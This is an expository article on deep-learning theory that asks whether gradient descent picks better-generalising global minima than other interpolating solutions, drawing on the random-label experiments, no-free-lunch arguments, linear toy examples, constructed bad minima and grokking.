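# Whether gradient descent finds better-generalising solutions than other global minima of deep networks

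## Networks that fit their training data exactly

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the many constants in its formula, until it reproduces a set of known examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the things in them. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than this task needs, and a great many settings of those weights reproduce the examples without error. Some of these settings also classify new photographs well, while others do no better than guessing. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to end at a setting that does well, and theorists disagree about why. It may steer towards good settings, or good settings may be so common that almost any method of finding a perfect fit would reach one.

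### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The architecture is the part of the formula that training does not change: the number of layers, the number of units in each and the connections between them. In a fully connected network, each unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to the sum. In what follows, biases count as weights. A common activation, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

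One of the networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* has a single hidden layer of 512 neurons. Its inputs are the 2,352 numbers that make up an image of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, and it has ten outputs, one for each category of image. The hidden layer has 2,352 × 512 + 512 weights and biases and the output layer has 512 × 10 + 10, for a total of 1,209,866. The training set held 50,000 images.

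Write f_w(x) for the output of a network with weights w on the input x. For n training examples (x_i, y_i), the training loss under the common squared-error rule is

L(w) = (1/n) Σ_i (f_w(x_i) − y_i)².

If L(w) = 0, the network fits every training example exactly. The loss cannot be negative, so w is a global minimum, also called an interpolating solution. Users care about how the network performs on other examples. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) sets out the standard assumption that training and future examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The test loss is the average loss over that distribution, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. At an interpolating solution the training loss is zero, so the gap equals the test loss.

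Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the step w ← w − η∇L(w), where the gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the training loss rises fastest and the learning rate η scales the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but makes the path noisier. Both methods use only the training loss, which is zero at every interpolating solution, whether or not that solution generalises well. So if gradient descent reliably finds solutions that generalise well, the cause must lie in the path the weights take or in the make-up of the set of interpolating solutions.

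Good prediction does not require a perfect fit, and Belkin notes that practitioners often stop training before they reach one. Some networks could not reach one because they have more training data than weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems with hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of tokens (fragments of text) to train on. The question of which perfect fit gradient descent finds therefore applies mostly to smaller systems, especially image classifiers, where perfect fits are routine.

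### Different weights, same function

Test loss depends on the function a network computes, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) calls two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input, including inputs outside the training set. A network with one hidden layer computes Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), where σ is the activation and the index j runs over the neurons. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of the sum, so the function stays the same. With 512 neurons there are 512! orderings, a number with 1,167 digits.

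ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. Since σ(αz) = ασ(z) for any positive α, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows. This rescaling fails for activations such as tanh, an S-shaped curve, but flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights still preserves the output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many more cases. For example, in the attention layers of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, multiplying one block of weights by an invertible matrix can be cancelled by a matching change to another block.

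### The surface of global minima

The global minima of a network can all compute the same function or compute different ones, as two toy networks show. The network f(x) = a·w·x fits the single training example x = 1, y = 1 exactly whenever aw = 1. These minima form a hyperbola, and every point on it computes the same function, f(x) = x. The network f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on the single example x = (1, 1), y = 1, has minima along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, and every point on this line computes a different function. For example, weights (1, 0) return the first input, while weights (½, ½) return the average of the two, so on the new input (1, 0) the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs ½.

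In each case, two weights and one constraint leave one dimension. Cooper (2018) proved the general statement for squared loss and smooth activations in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*. Each training example gives an equation, f_w(x_i) − y_i = 0, in the network's p weights. A smooth equation typically removes one dimension, so n examples leave a surface of dimension p − n.

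To make "typically" precise, Cooper treats the n errors as a single map from weights to lists of errors and studies the weights it sends to zero. By Sard's theorem, for almost every target value, the set of weights sent to that value is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − n. If zero is an exception, an arbitrarily small change to the labels removes the problem. When each example has k outputs, it supplies k equations, and the dimension is p − kn. A later paper, *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026), uses the same count as a lower bound on the dimension, since n examples with one output each impose at most n constraints.

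For the example network, the count gives 1,209,866 − 10 × 50,000 = 709,866 dimensions. (The theorem doesn't quite cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero, but it does cover a slightly rounded ReLU.) Zhao and colleagues attribute much of this redundancy to symmetry, but the share looks small for this network. Rescaling gives one direction per hidden neuron, 512 in total, and reordering gives only isolated copies. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* treats rescaling and reordering as the complete list of symmetries for feedforward ReLU networks. Moving along nearly all the remaining directions should then, as in the second toy network, keep the training outputs fixed but change the outputs for other inputs. This is why one global minimum can predict better than another.

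Cooper's count allows the surface to be empty, so one also needs to know that a perfect fit exists. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can assign any numbers whatever to n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction is short:

- Choose a direction along which the n inputs all fall at different positions, and put them in order.
- Give each input a neuron whose threshold lies just below that input's position and above the one before, so that the neuron outputs zero for all earlier inputs.
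- Set the outgoing weight of neuron 1 to fit the first label, then that of neuron 2 to correct the second, and so on. No later neuron disturbs an earlier fit.

For 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, the network in the theorem needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the example network. However, the theorem covers only one output per image, and the example network has ten.

It is less clear whether the minima form a single connected set. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) starts from the smallest network that can reach zero loss and assumes that its solution is unique up to reordering of its neurons. It shows that adding one neuron to each layer joins all the reordered copies into a single surface. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that for one class of overparameterised networks all global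 minima lie in one connected valley. But Cooper (2020), in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, observes that the strongest results about the landscape need networks much wider than those in use, some with more neurons per layer than there are training examples. The example network has 512 neurons and is trained on 50,000 examples. For networks of ordinary width, the evidence is experimental. Two training runs end at different minima, and researchers can often build a low-loss path between them.

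### Classification has no finite minimum

Image classifiers usually train on a different loss, cross-entropy. A function called softmax turns the network's outputs, one per category, into probabilities, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the correct category's probability. That probability is always below one, so the loss is always above zero.

With two categories, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the amount by which the correct output exceeds the wrong one. The loss is 0.31 at m = 1 and 0.00005 at m = 10. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers the loss further, so no finite scale minimises it. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear classifier can separate the categories, gradient descent drives its loss to zero while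 the size of its weights grows without limit. *Theory IIIb* (2018) makes the corresponding point for deep ReLU networks.

Strictly speaking, a classifier trained on cross-entropy has no global minimum. Researchers who refer to one mean either weights that make no errors on the training set or the limit that the classifier approaches as its weights grow. An exact fit under squared loss confines the weights to a surface of lower dimension than the weight space, so a random draw of weights has essentially no chance of landing on it. Zero classification errors is a looser requirement, and the weights that meet it fill a region with positive volume, because a small enough change to them leaves every answer the same.

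### The random-label experiment

Older statistical advice was to distrust a perfect fit, and Belkin cites a popular textbook's warning that a model with zero training error is likely to generalise poorly. By the mid-2010s, large networks were regularly fitting their training data exactly and still generalising well. One possible explanation was that their architecture or size kept them from fitting data that was too arbitrary, and Zhang and colleagues tested this.

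"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) compared networks trained on the true labels of CIFAR-10 with the same networks trained on labels picked at random for every training image, using the same SGD settings for both. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks included convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and fully connected ones. The figures below come from runs without explicit regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

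| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Same, without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
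| Fully connected, 1 layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

All five networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. On random labels they reached at least 99%, but their test accuracy was about 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten categories. Fitting the random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

The networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were randomised, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without any change to its training settings. Removing random cropping and the penalty on large weights lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 89.05% to 85.75%, so regularisation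 could not account for the good results either.

These results show that neither how closely a network fits its training data nor how many labellings it could fit is enough to explain good prediction. Both are nearly the same in the third and last columns of the table, yet test accuracy differs between those columns by tens of percentage points. The experiment also shows that the network and optimiser do not guarantee a small generalisation gap on every dataset. Any bias they have towards particular perfect fits must suit natural images with true labels. Simon and colleagues connect this with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data.

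### Training method or architecture

The training method may be one reason that networks that fit their training data exactly can still generalise well. Soudry and colleagues state that most global minima of the training loss will not generalise well, but that the optimisation algorithm leads to one that does. Theorists call such a tendency an implicit bias, and for some simple models they can prove which solutions gradient descent tends to reach. Zhang and colleagues also noted that not every model that fits the data generalises, and they looked to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for an explanation of the difference.

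Networks that fit their training data exactly may generalise well because of their architecture rather than because of gradient descent. The architecture determines which function each setting of the weights computes. Among the settings that fit the training data, those that predict well on new data may take up a far larger volume than those that predict badly. If this view, known as the volume hypothesis, is right, drawing weights at random until they fit the training data would also usually produce a network that generalises well. Gradient descent would then matter mainly because it is faster.

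The random-label experiment cannot show whether good generalisation comes from the architecture or from gradient descent, because it used the same architecture and training method for both the true and the random labels. Separating the two causes requires holding the architecture and data fixed and replacing gradient descent with a method that selects among global minima without a bias of its own. The answer may differ between networks, and both causes could contribute in the same network. Soudry and colleagues' use of "most" is also unclear, because there are infinitely many global minima and "most" of them has no meaning without a rule for weighting different regions of the set.

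Theorists have not settled the matter. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 republication by Zhang and colleagues, reported much progress but no full mathematical account. Five years later, Simon and colleagues write that it is unclear how a good function gets selected from the enormous class a deep network can represent. They say researchers widely believe that networks are biased towards simple functions, but have characterised this bias precisely only in highly specific settings. They list as an open problem whether networks in general minimise some exact measure of complexity. They expect close study of the training process to explain how the function is selected. Supporters of the volume hypothesis would dispute that expectation, since they think most details of training make little difference to which function the network learns.

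## Better than which other minima

Whether gradient descent finds better-generalising solutions than other global minima depends on the comparison. The claim can mean that gradient descent's solution

- has the smallest generalisation gap of all global minima;
- has a lower test loss than the solution of any other rule that sees only the training data;
- has a lower test loss than a typical global minimum;
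- has the tightest provable bound on its gap;
- has a lower test loss than the worst global minimum.

Read literally, the claim is the one at the top of this list, and it is false in general.

### Two weights and one training point

The network is again f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The labels come from a target function with weights (1, 0), which returns the first input. The training set is the single point x = (2, 1) with label y = 2. The network fits this point whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the global minima form a line. If the coordinates of new inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the test loss equals the squared distance between the network's weights and the target's.

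| Global minimum | Squared length of the weights | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 5 |
| (−10, 22) | 584 | 605 |

Gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (0.8, 0.4), the point on the line closest to the origin, because each step moves the weights along the training input (2, 1).

### The best of all global minima

If the labels are correct and some setting of the weights computes the target, that setting fits every training example and makes no errors on new ones, so it is a global minimum with a gap of zero. Gradient descent cannot generalise better than this minimum, and equals it only when it recovers the target, which it does not do in the example.

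*Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that a function's generalisation gap does not depend on the method that found it. The paper also proves that an overparameterised linear model can fit both its training set and its test set exactly with weights that have arbitrarily large norm and are arbitrarily far from the true ones. Minima that generalise very well can therefore lie in places that gradient descent from zero would never reach.

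The argument applies only if the network can compute the target function, and nobody knows whether a given network can do so for photographs. If it can't, some global minima still generalise better than others, but they all have the same training loss, so the loss can't be used to pick out the best.

A large enough network can fit wrong training labels and still have close to the lowest possible error on new data. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a two-category problem are flipped at random, in both the training set and new data. No classifier can then have an expected error below 10% on new data. A function that gives the correct label everywhere except in a tiny ball around each mislabelled training point, where it gives the wrong one, fits the whole training set. Its expected error on new data exceeds 10% only because a new input occasionally lands in one of the balls, and shrinking the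 balls brings the error arbitrarily close to 10%. A large enough network can approximate such a function.

*Fitting Elephants* (2021) draws a curve of this kind through 50 noisy points scattered around a straight line. The curve stays close to the line and spikes only near the data points. Belkin calculates the error caused by one wrong label on a simplex, the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, whose d + 1 corners are the training points. The correct label is +1 everywhere, but one corner is labelled −1. Interpolating linearly between the corners and taking the sign gives the wrong answer on only 1/2^d of the volume, which is less than a thousandth in ten dimensions.

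For linear regression, there is a formula for how much worse gradient descent does than the best global minimum. *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression* (Oravkin and Rebeschini, 2021) studies this minimum, the "best possible interpolator", which starts from the true weights and adds the correction that fits the noise with the least increase in test loss. It can't be computed in practice because it depends on the true weights and the noise. With d weights, n examples, noise of variance σ² and inputs that vary equally in all directions, the correction raises test loss by about σ²n/(d − n) when d and n are large. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent from zero has the same increase from noise and a further increase of r²(1 − n/d), where r² is the squared length of the true weights. With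 d = 1,000, n = 200, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, test loss is higher than that of the true weights by about 0.06 for the best minimum and about 0.86 for gradient descent.

### Other rules that see the same data

It is fairer to compare gradient descent with other rules that choose a solution from the training data without knowing the target than with the target itself. Even among these rules, which one generalises best depends on the target. In the two-weight example, the rule "choose the minimum with w₂ = 0" returns (1, 0) and has a lower test loss than gradient descent. If the true weights were (0, 2), the training point would be the same, but that rule would have a test loss of 5, compared with 3.2 for gradient descent.

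The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. The training set labels six of the eight possible bowls as tasty or not, which leaves four possible labellings of the other two. Any prediction is right about both bowls under one labelling, about one bowl under two, and about neither under one. Every learning rule, including gradient descent and coin-flipping, therefore has an average error of ½ on these bowls. The theorem also has a worst-case form, which Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, credit to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. In this form, for every learner there is a task on which it probably does badly and another learner does perfectly.

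The obvious objection is that the average over all conceivable targets is irrelevant. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that weighting all targets equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum and colleagues note that a program can shorten a random string of labels by k bits with probability at most 2^(1−k), so the uniform average consists almost entirely of labellings with no pattern. Trained networks, by contrast, can compress the labels of CIFAR-10 substantially. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers all 2^128 yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. A preference for simple functions gains nothing on average over the whole set, but it can do much better than chance if there is reason to expect a fairly simple target. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product of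 two vectors indexed by the possible targets, so an algorithm does well when its preferences match the targets that actually occur.

The claim that gradient descent beats every other rule is true or false only for a specified family of targets. It is true for a linear network with d weights and n linearly independent, noiseless training points when each true weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under the same assumption about new inputs, test loss is still the squared distance between the learned and true weights. The training data determine the true weights along n directions and carry no information about the other d − n. Gradient descent from zero gets the n directions exactly right and leaves the rest at zero. Each missing component has a mean square of one, so the mean test loss is d − n. Hastie and colleagues' formula, r²(1 − n/d), gives the same result because r² averages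 d.

No rule does better, whether or not it fits the training data. After seeing that data, we still know only that each missing component is standard normal, so the guess with the smallest mean squared error is its mean, zero.

A different family has a different best rule. Suppose that in the two-weight example the second true weight is typically a tenth the size of the first. The best rule then picks roughly (0.998, 0.005), which for the target (1, 0) has a test loss of 0.00003 instead of 0.2. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) analyses this for preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies every gradient by a fixed matrix. Without noise, the best matrix among those considered is the covariance of the true weights, which is usually unknown. Plain gradient descent is best when the true weights have roughly equal sizes in all directions.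 Natural gradient descent, which uses the inverse covariance of the inputs, is best when the true weights are concentrated in directions along which the inputs hardly vary.

When the data are noisy, gradient descent's solution can generalise much worse than another global minimum. Oravkin and Rebeschini consider a model with twice as many weights as examples, in which half the input coordinates vary much less than the others. If the variances are 1 and 0.0001, and both the noise variance and r² are 1, their formulas give an excess loss of about 51 for gradient descent's solution and less than about 1.3 for another solution that also fits the data exactly. Computing the second solution requires the covariance of the inputs and the signal-to-noise ratio, but in simulations a version that estimated both from the training data did almost as well.

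There is some evidence that these results carry over to small nonlinear networks. Amari and colleagues fitted two-layer ReLU networks to 1,024 images labelled by another network. As they added noise to the labels, the test loss of plain gradient descent rose faster than that of natural gradient descent. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) compared trained networks with the best possible predictor for labels from a known kind of one-hidden-layer teacher network. They trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The trained networks came close to optimal performance only when their width roughly matched the number of features learnable from the data. With the number of examples fixed, a narrower network beat one as wide as the teacher.

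### A typical global minimum

The minima in the two-weight example form an infinitely long line, and no probability distribution spreads evenly over an infinite line. "Typical", like "most", therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a prior over weights, a distribution from which to draw them before seeing any data. Guess and check draws from the prior until a draw fits the training data, and the result is a random interpolating solution. (Under squared loss one accepts a small error and lets it shrink.)

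With a standard normal prior on both weights, gradient descent does better than the typical minimum in the example. The random solution has a mean test loss of 1.2, compared with 0.2 for gradient descent, although its loss is lower than gradient descent's in about 31% of draws.

The same holds on average over targets. In the family with d standard normal true weights, a random interpolating solution from the same prior also gets the n directions right, but it draws the other d − n at random. The difference between two independent standard normal variables has a mean square of two, so the solution's mean test loss is 2(d − n), twice that of gradient descent from zero. *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026) derives the same factor of two for finding communities in random graphs, where one random draw from the possible answers, weighted by how well they explain the data, has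 exactly twice the expected squared error of their weighted average.

This result is less helpful for deep networks. In a linear network, the average of several minima is itself a minimum, and gradient descent from zero finds it. But the average output of many deep networks may not be the output of any single network of that architecture, so the factor of two doesn't settle how gradient descent's solution compares with other minima.

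Even in the linear case, gradient descent's advantage comes from its starting point. The formula for its limit in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues, 2020) shows that gradient descent never changes the weights in the d − n directions that the data do not constrain. If it starts from standard normal weights instead of zero, it keeps those random components and ends exactly at a random interpolating solution, with a mean test loss of 2(d − n). Conversely, if the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, random solutions have a mean test loss of 1.01(d − n), almost as low as that of gradient descent from zero.

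Which solutions are typical also depends on how the network's formula uses its weights. Replacing w₁ and w₂ in the example with u₁³ and u₂³, the cubes of two new weights, doesn't change which functions the network can compute. But cubing pushes numbers between −1 and 1 towards zero, so a standard normal prior on u₁ and u₂ favours functions that nearly ignore one of the inputs. The share of random interpolating solutions with a test loss below 0.01 rises from about 7% to about 25%, because the target (1, 0) also ignores an input. The share might not rise for a target with two sizeable weights.

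*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a uniform prior over a deep network's weights yields a non-uniform prior over functions, which favours functions that need few of the weights. If a narrow teacher network could have produced the labels, a typical interpolating solution generalises well. For noisy labels, *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that random interpolating solutions overfit to a limited degree in networks whose units output only zero or one. Their loss is worse than the best achievable, but they are not useless.

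### The tightest provable bound

The solution with the lowest upper bound on the test loss or the generalisation gap need not have the lowest test loss. In the two-weight example, any bound that increases with the length of the weight vector is lowest at gradient descent's solution, (0.8, 0.4), but the longer vector (1, 0) has zero test loss.

Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution*, study stability, the average rise in loss on an example when it is left out of the training set. They prove that, among interpolating solutions of a linear model with fixed features, the one with the smallest norm minimises an upper bound on this quantity. Gradient descent converges to that solution. They conclude that it "has the best test error", which does not follow from minimising the bound. In their simulation, with 1,000 weights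 and 200 noiseless examples, test loss rose with a solution's distance from the smallest-norm one. But the true weights also fit noiseless data and have zero test loss, which the smallest-norm solution does not achieve.

Length can be measured in more than one way. Vaswani and colleagues prove that every interpolating solution of a linear regression is the shortest under some quadratic measure of length, and that gradient descent with some preconditioner reaches it. They also searched for the measure that gave the smallest upper bound on test loss. With noisy labels, this bound was smaller than the one for ordinary length, but too loose for the resulting solutions to generalise better in practice.

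### The worst global minimum

Beating the worst minimum is easy. Under squared loss, a linear network with more weights than examples usually has no worst minimum, because the test loss grows without limit along the line in the example. For a classifier, reversing the earlier construction gives a function that outputs the training labels only in tiny balls around the training points and a wrong answer everywhere else. This function fits the training data perfectly but is wrong on almost every new input. Random guessing does better, and the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on correctly labelled photographs do much better.

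However, the update rule does not exclude such minima. The gradient is zero at every global minimum, so gradient descent that starts at (−10, 22) in the two-weight example stays there, with a test loss of 605.

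## Poor minima that gradient descent can reach

Gradient descent can reach a global minimum that generalises poorly even when it starts elsewhere. How easily it does so depends on the starting weights and on parts of the training procedure that theorists often leave out. The classic experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and mostly use image classifiers that are small by current standards.

### Starting from memorised noise

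Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained classifiers in two stages. They first made copies of every training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, gave each copy a random label and trained the network until it fitted the copies. They then trained the network from the resulting weights on the original images with the true labels. The first stage uses no true labels, so they could build the bad starting point without knowing which functions generalise badly.

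For comparison, they trained the same networks on the true labels, starting from ordinary random weights. For plain SGD, they left out the usual data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), penalty on the squared size of the weights, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. In every setting, the networks fitted at least 99.99% of the training examples on average.

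| Training on true labels | From random weights | From weights that fit random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The bad starting point lowered plain SGD's test accuracy by 29 points. Across four architectures and four image datasets, the drop reached 40% on CIFAR-100.

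Plain SGD hardly moved from the bad start. Liu and colleagues measured the distance between the initial and final weights and divided it by the norm of the final weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.87 when training from random weights to fit the random labels, and only 0.21 when training from there to fit the true ones. With all three additions, the ratio for the second stage was 12.4. Much of that came from the weights shrinking, since a ratio that large requires the starting weights to have at least 11 times the norm of the final ones.

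Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more to the success of large networks than researchers had thought, but their results support the narrower claim that it mainly freed the network from a bad start. Plain SGD reached 84.8% from ordinary random weights without any regularisation. Momentum alone also closed nearly the whole gap, although it does not penalise complex functions. Liu and colleagues note that a few iterations at an enormous learning rate might also free plain SGD from the bad start, and they kept to standard schedules to exclude that effect.

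### Minima built to misclassify

Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, had already produced bad minima by adding misleading examples to the training set. Huang and colleagues, in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, instead added a term to the loss that is low when the network misclassifies a separate set of examples from the same source. A large enough network can drive both the original loss and this term to nearly zero. It then fits its training set perfectly and is wrong about most other inputs.

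On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy with the ordinary loss and 28.2% with the poisoned one. Both networks started from the same weights and fitted the whole training set. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, Huang and colleagues also started poisoned training from points along an ordinary SGD path, and found a bad minimum close to every one.

They argue that ordinary SGD misses these minima because their basins have far less volume. They define the basin of a minimum as the surrounding region in which the loss stays below a cutoff. To estimate its volume in d dimensions, they measured the distance r from the minimum to the basin's edge in 3,000 random directions and averaged r^d. On SVHN, the basins of good minima had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those of bad ones. A modest difference in width is enough to produce such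 a ratio. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of one they trained, a basin about 9% wider in every direction has 10^10,000 times the volume.

The estimate is rough because, in so many dimensions, the average of r^d depends almost entirely on rare directions in which the basin is very wide, and 3,000 samples will miss most of them. It also compares only single basins, so if bad minima outnumbered good ones by an even larger factor, a random search would still end at a bad one.

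Wu and colleagues made a similar argument about starting points. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with initial weights drawn from four different distributions. All the runs fitted the training set, and mean test accuracy ranged from 79.1% to 84.6% across the distributions. They concluded that training reaches a good minimum from almost the whole space of starting points. But they inferred the size of this region from the fact that training ends well, which is what needs explaining.

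Huang and colleagues also trained one network, VGG13, with 11 gradient methods and two they class as non-gradient. Every method generalised far better than a linear model of comparable size, which fitted the CIFAR-10 training set but classified only 49% of the test images correctly. The researchers infer that the shape of the loss surface accounts for much of the good generalisation, regardless of the optimiser. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unusual methods they name, L-BFGS and ProxProp, also improve a starting set of weights through a series of local changes. A bias common to all local search would give the same result.

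### Large initial weights and delayed generalisation

A network can also fit its training data but generalise poorly, then generalise well after further training. In grokking, training accuracy reaches nearly 100% early, while test accuracy stays low for a long time and then jumps. Power and colleagues first described this in 2022 in small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo a prime number.

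On ordinary data, researchers have to induce grokking. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) did so on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 1,000 and multiplying the initial weights by a constant greater than one. In *Omnigrok* (2022), a network with initial weights three times the standard size showed a sharp drop in test loss after about 10,000 steps, while one with standard initial weights showed no such delay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) scales the initial weights by six to get grokking on MNIST and leaves them at the standard size for comparison.

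Grokking also usually involves weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In modular addition experiments in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), larger initial weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump in test accuracy.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove how such a delay can arise. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, with weight decay of strength λ. As λ approaches zero, training splits into two phases. The weights first move almost as if there were no weight decay and settle on the surface of minima. Then, over a time of order 1/λ, they drift along that surface in the direction that shortens the weight vector fastest.

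The two-weight example behaves this way if it starts at (−10, 22). With a small λ, the weights move along the line of global minima towards (0.8, 0.4) instead of staying where they are, and the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt). By time 5/λ, the test loss has fallen from 605 to about 0.37, while the training loss has stayed close to zero.

The theorem concerns only optimisation, so it gives no guarantee about test loss. Shorter weight vectors often generalise better, but the minimum (1, 0) shows that they do not always. The theorem also does not cover classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because their weights grow without limit.

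Whether grokking needs weight decay depends on the task. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) found that weight decay is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. It argues that large initial weights put the network in a "lazy" regime, in which it behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and that the network generalises once it starts to learn new features. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also presents a theoretical model in which generalisation is delayed even without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues accept that grokking can occur without weight decay in classification but know of no such cases in regression, where a network predicts numbers under a loss such as squared error. When weight decay is used, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) predicts that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the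 product of learning rate and weight decay, and results from an 84 × 90 grid of networks trained on modular addition matched this prediction.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compared networks along the training path with typical networks of the same training loss. For a one-layer transformer, they limited the weights to roughly the range that normal training covers and estimated how much of that space gives each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Ordinary random sampling would almost never visit the rarer combinations, so they used a sampler that steers away from combinations it has already visited until it covers them all evenly. They estimated the relative volume of each combination from the amount of steering needed.

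In two arithmetic tasks, x + y and x² + y modulo 67, networks that generalise made up most of the parameter volume at low training loss. For a long stretch of training, networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, had the same low loss but much lower test accuracy than those networks typically had. In the linear example, by contrast, gradient descent from zero generalised better than the typical minimum. In a third task, x³ + xy² + y modulo 67, the trained networks did not generalise at any point in training, and neither did the typical low-loss network.

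Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no barrier between the memorising and the generalising networks, as the volume does not shrink and the training loss does not rise along the way. They compare the delay between memorising and generalising to how glass forms. A liquid that cools too fast sets in a disordered state and then rearranges very slowly. Similarly, training lowers the loss so fast that the weights get stuck among memorising solutions, where gradients are tiny. When the researchers held the length of the weight vector at 30, the delay largely disappeared and AdamW's path lay close to that of the typical network. They also built an optimiser with more random exploration, which generalised in about 2,000 steps, as AdamW did, but with almost no delay. Its weight vector grew to a length of about 175, so a short vector is not necessary. The work covers only one-layer transformers on modular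 arithmetic, and the new optimiser is unstable near generalisation.

In a follow-up, *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the account by measuring how far the weights travel in 20 passes over the data. The distance fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first hundred passes, and towards 0.0001 by the ten-thousandth. Generalisation came much sooner if they randomly exchanged 1% of the weights within each layer whenever the path became too straight, or if they added strong random noise.

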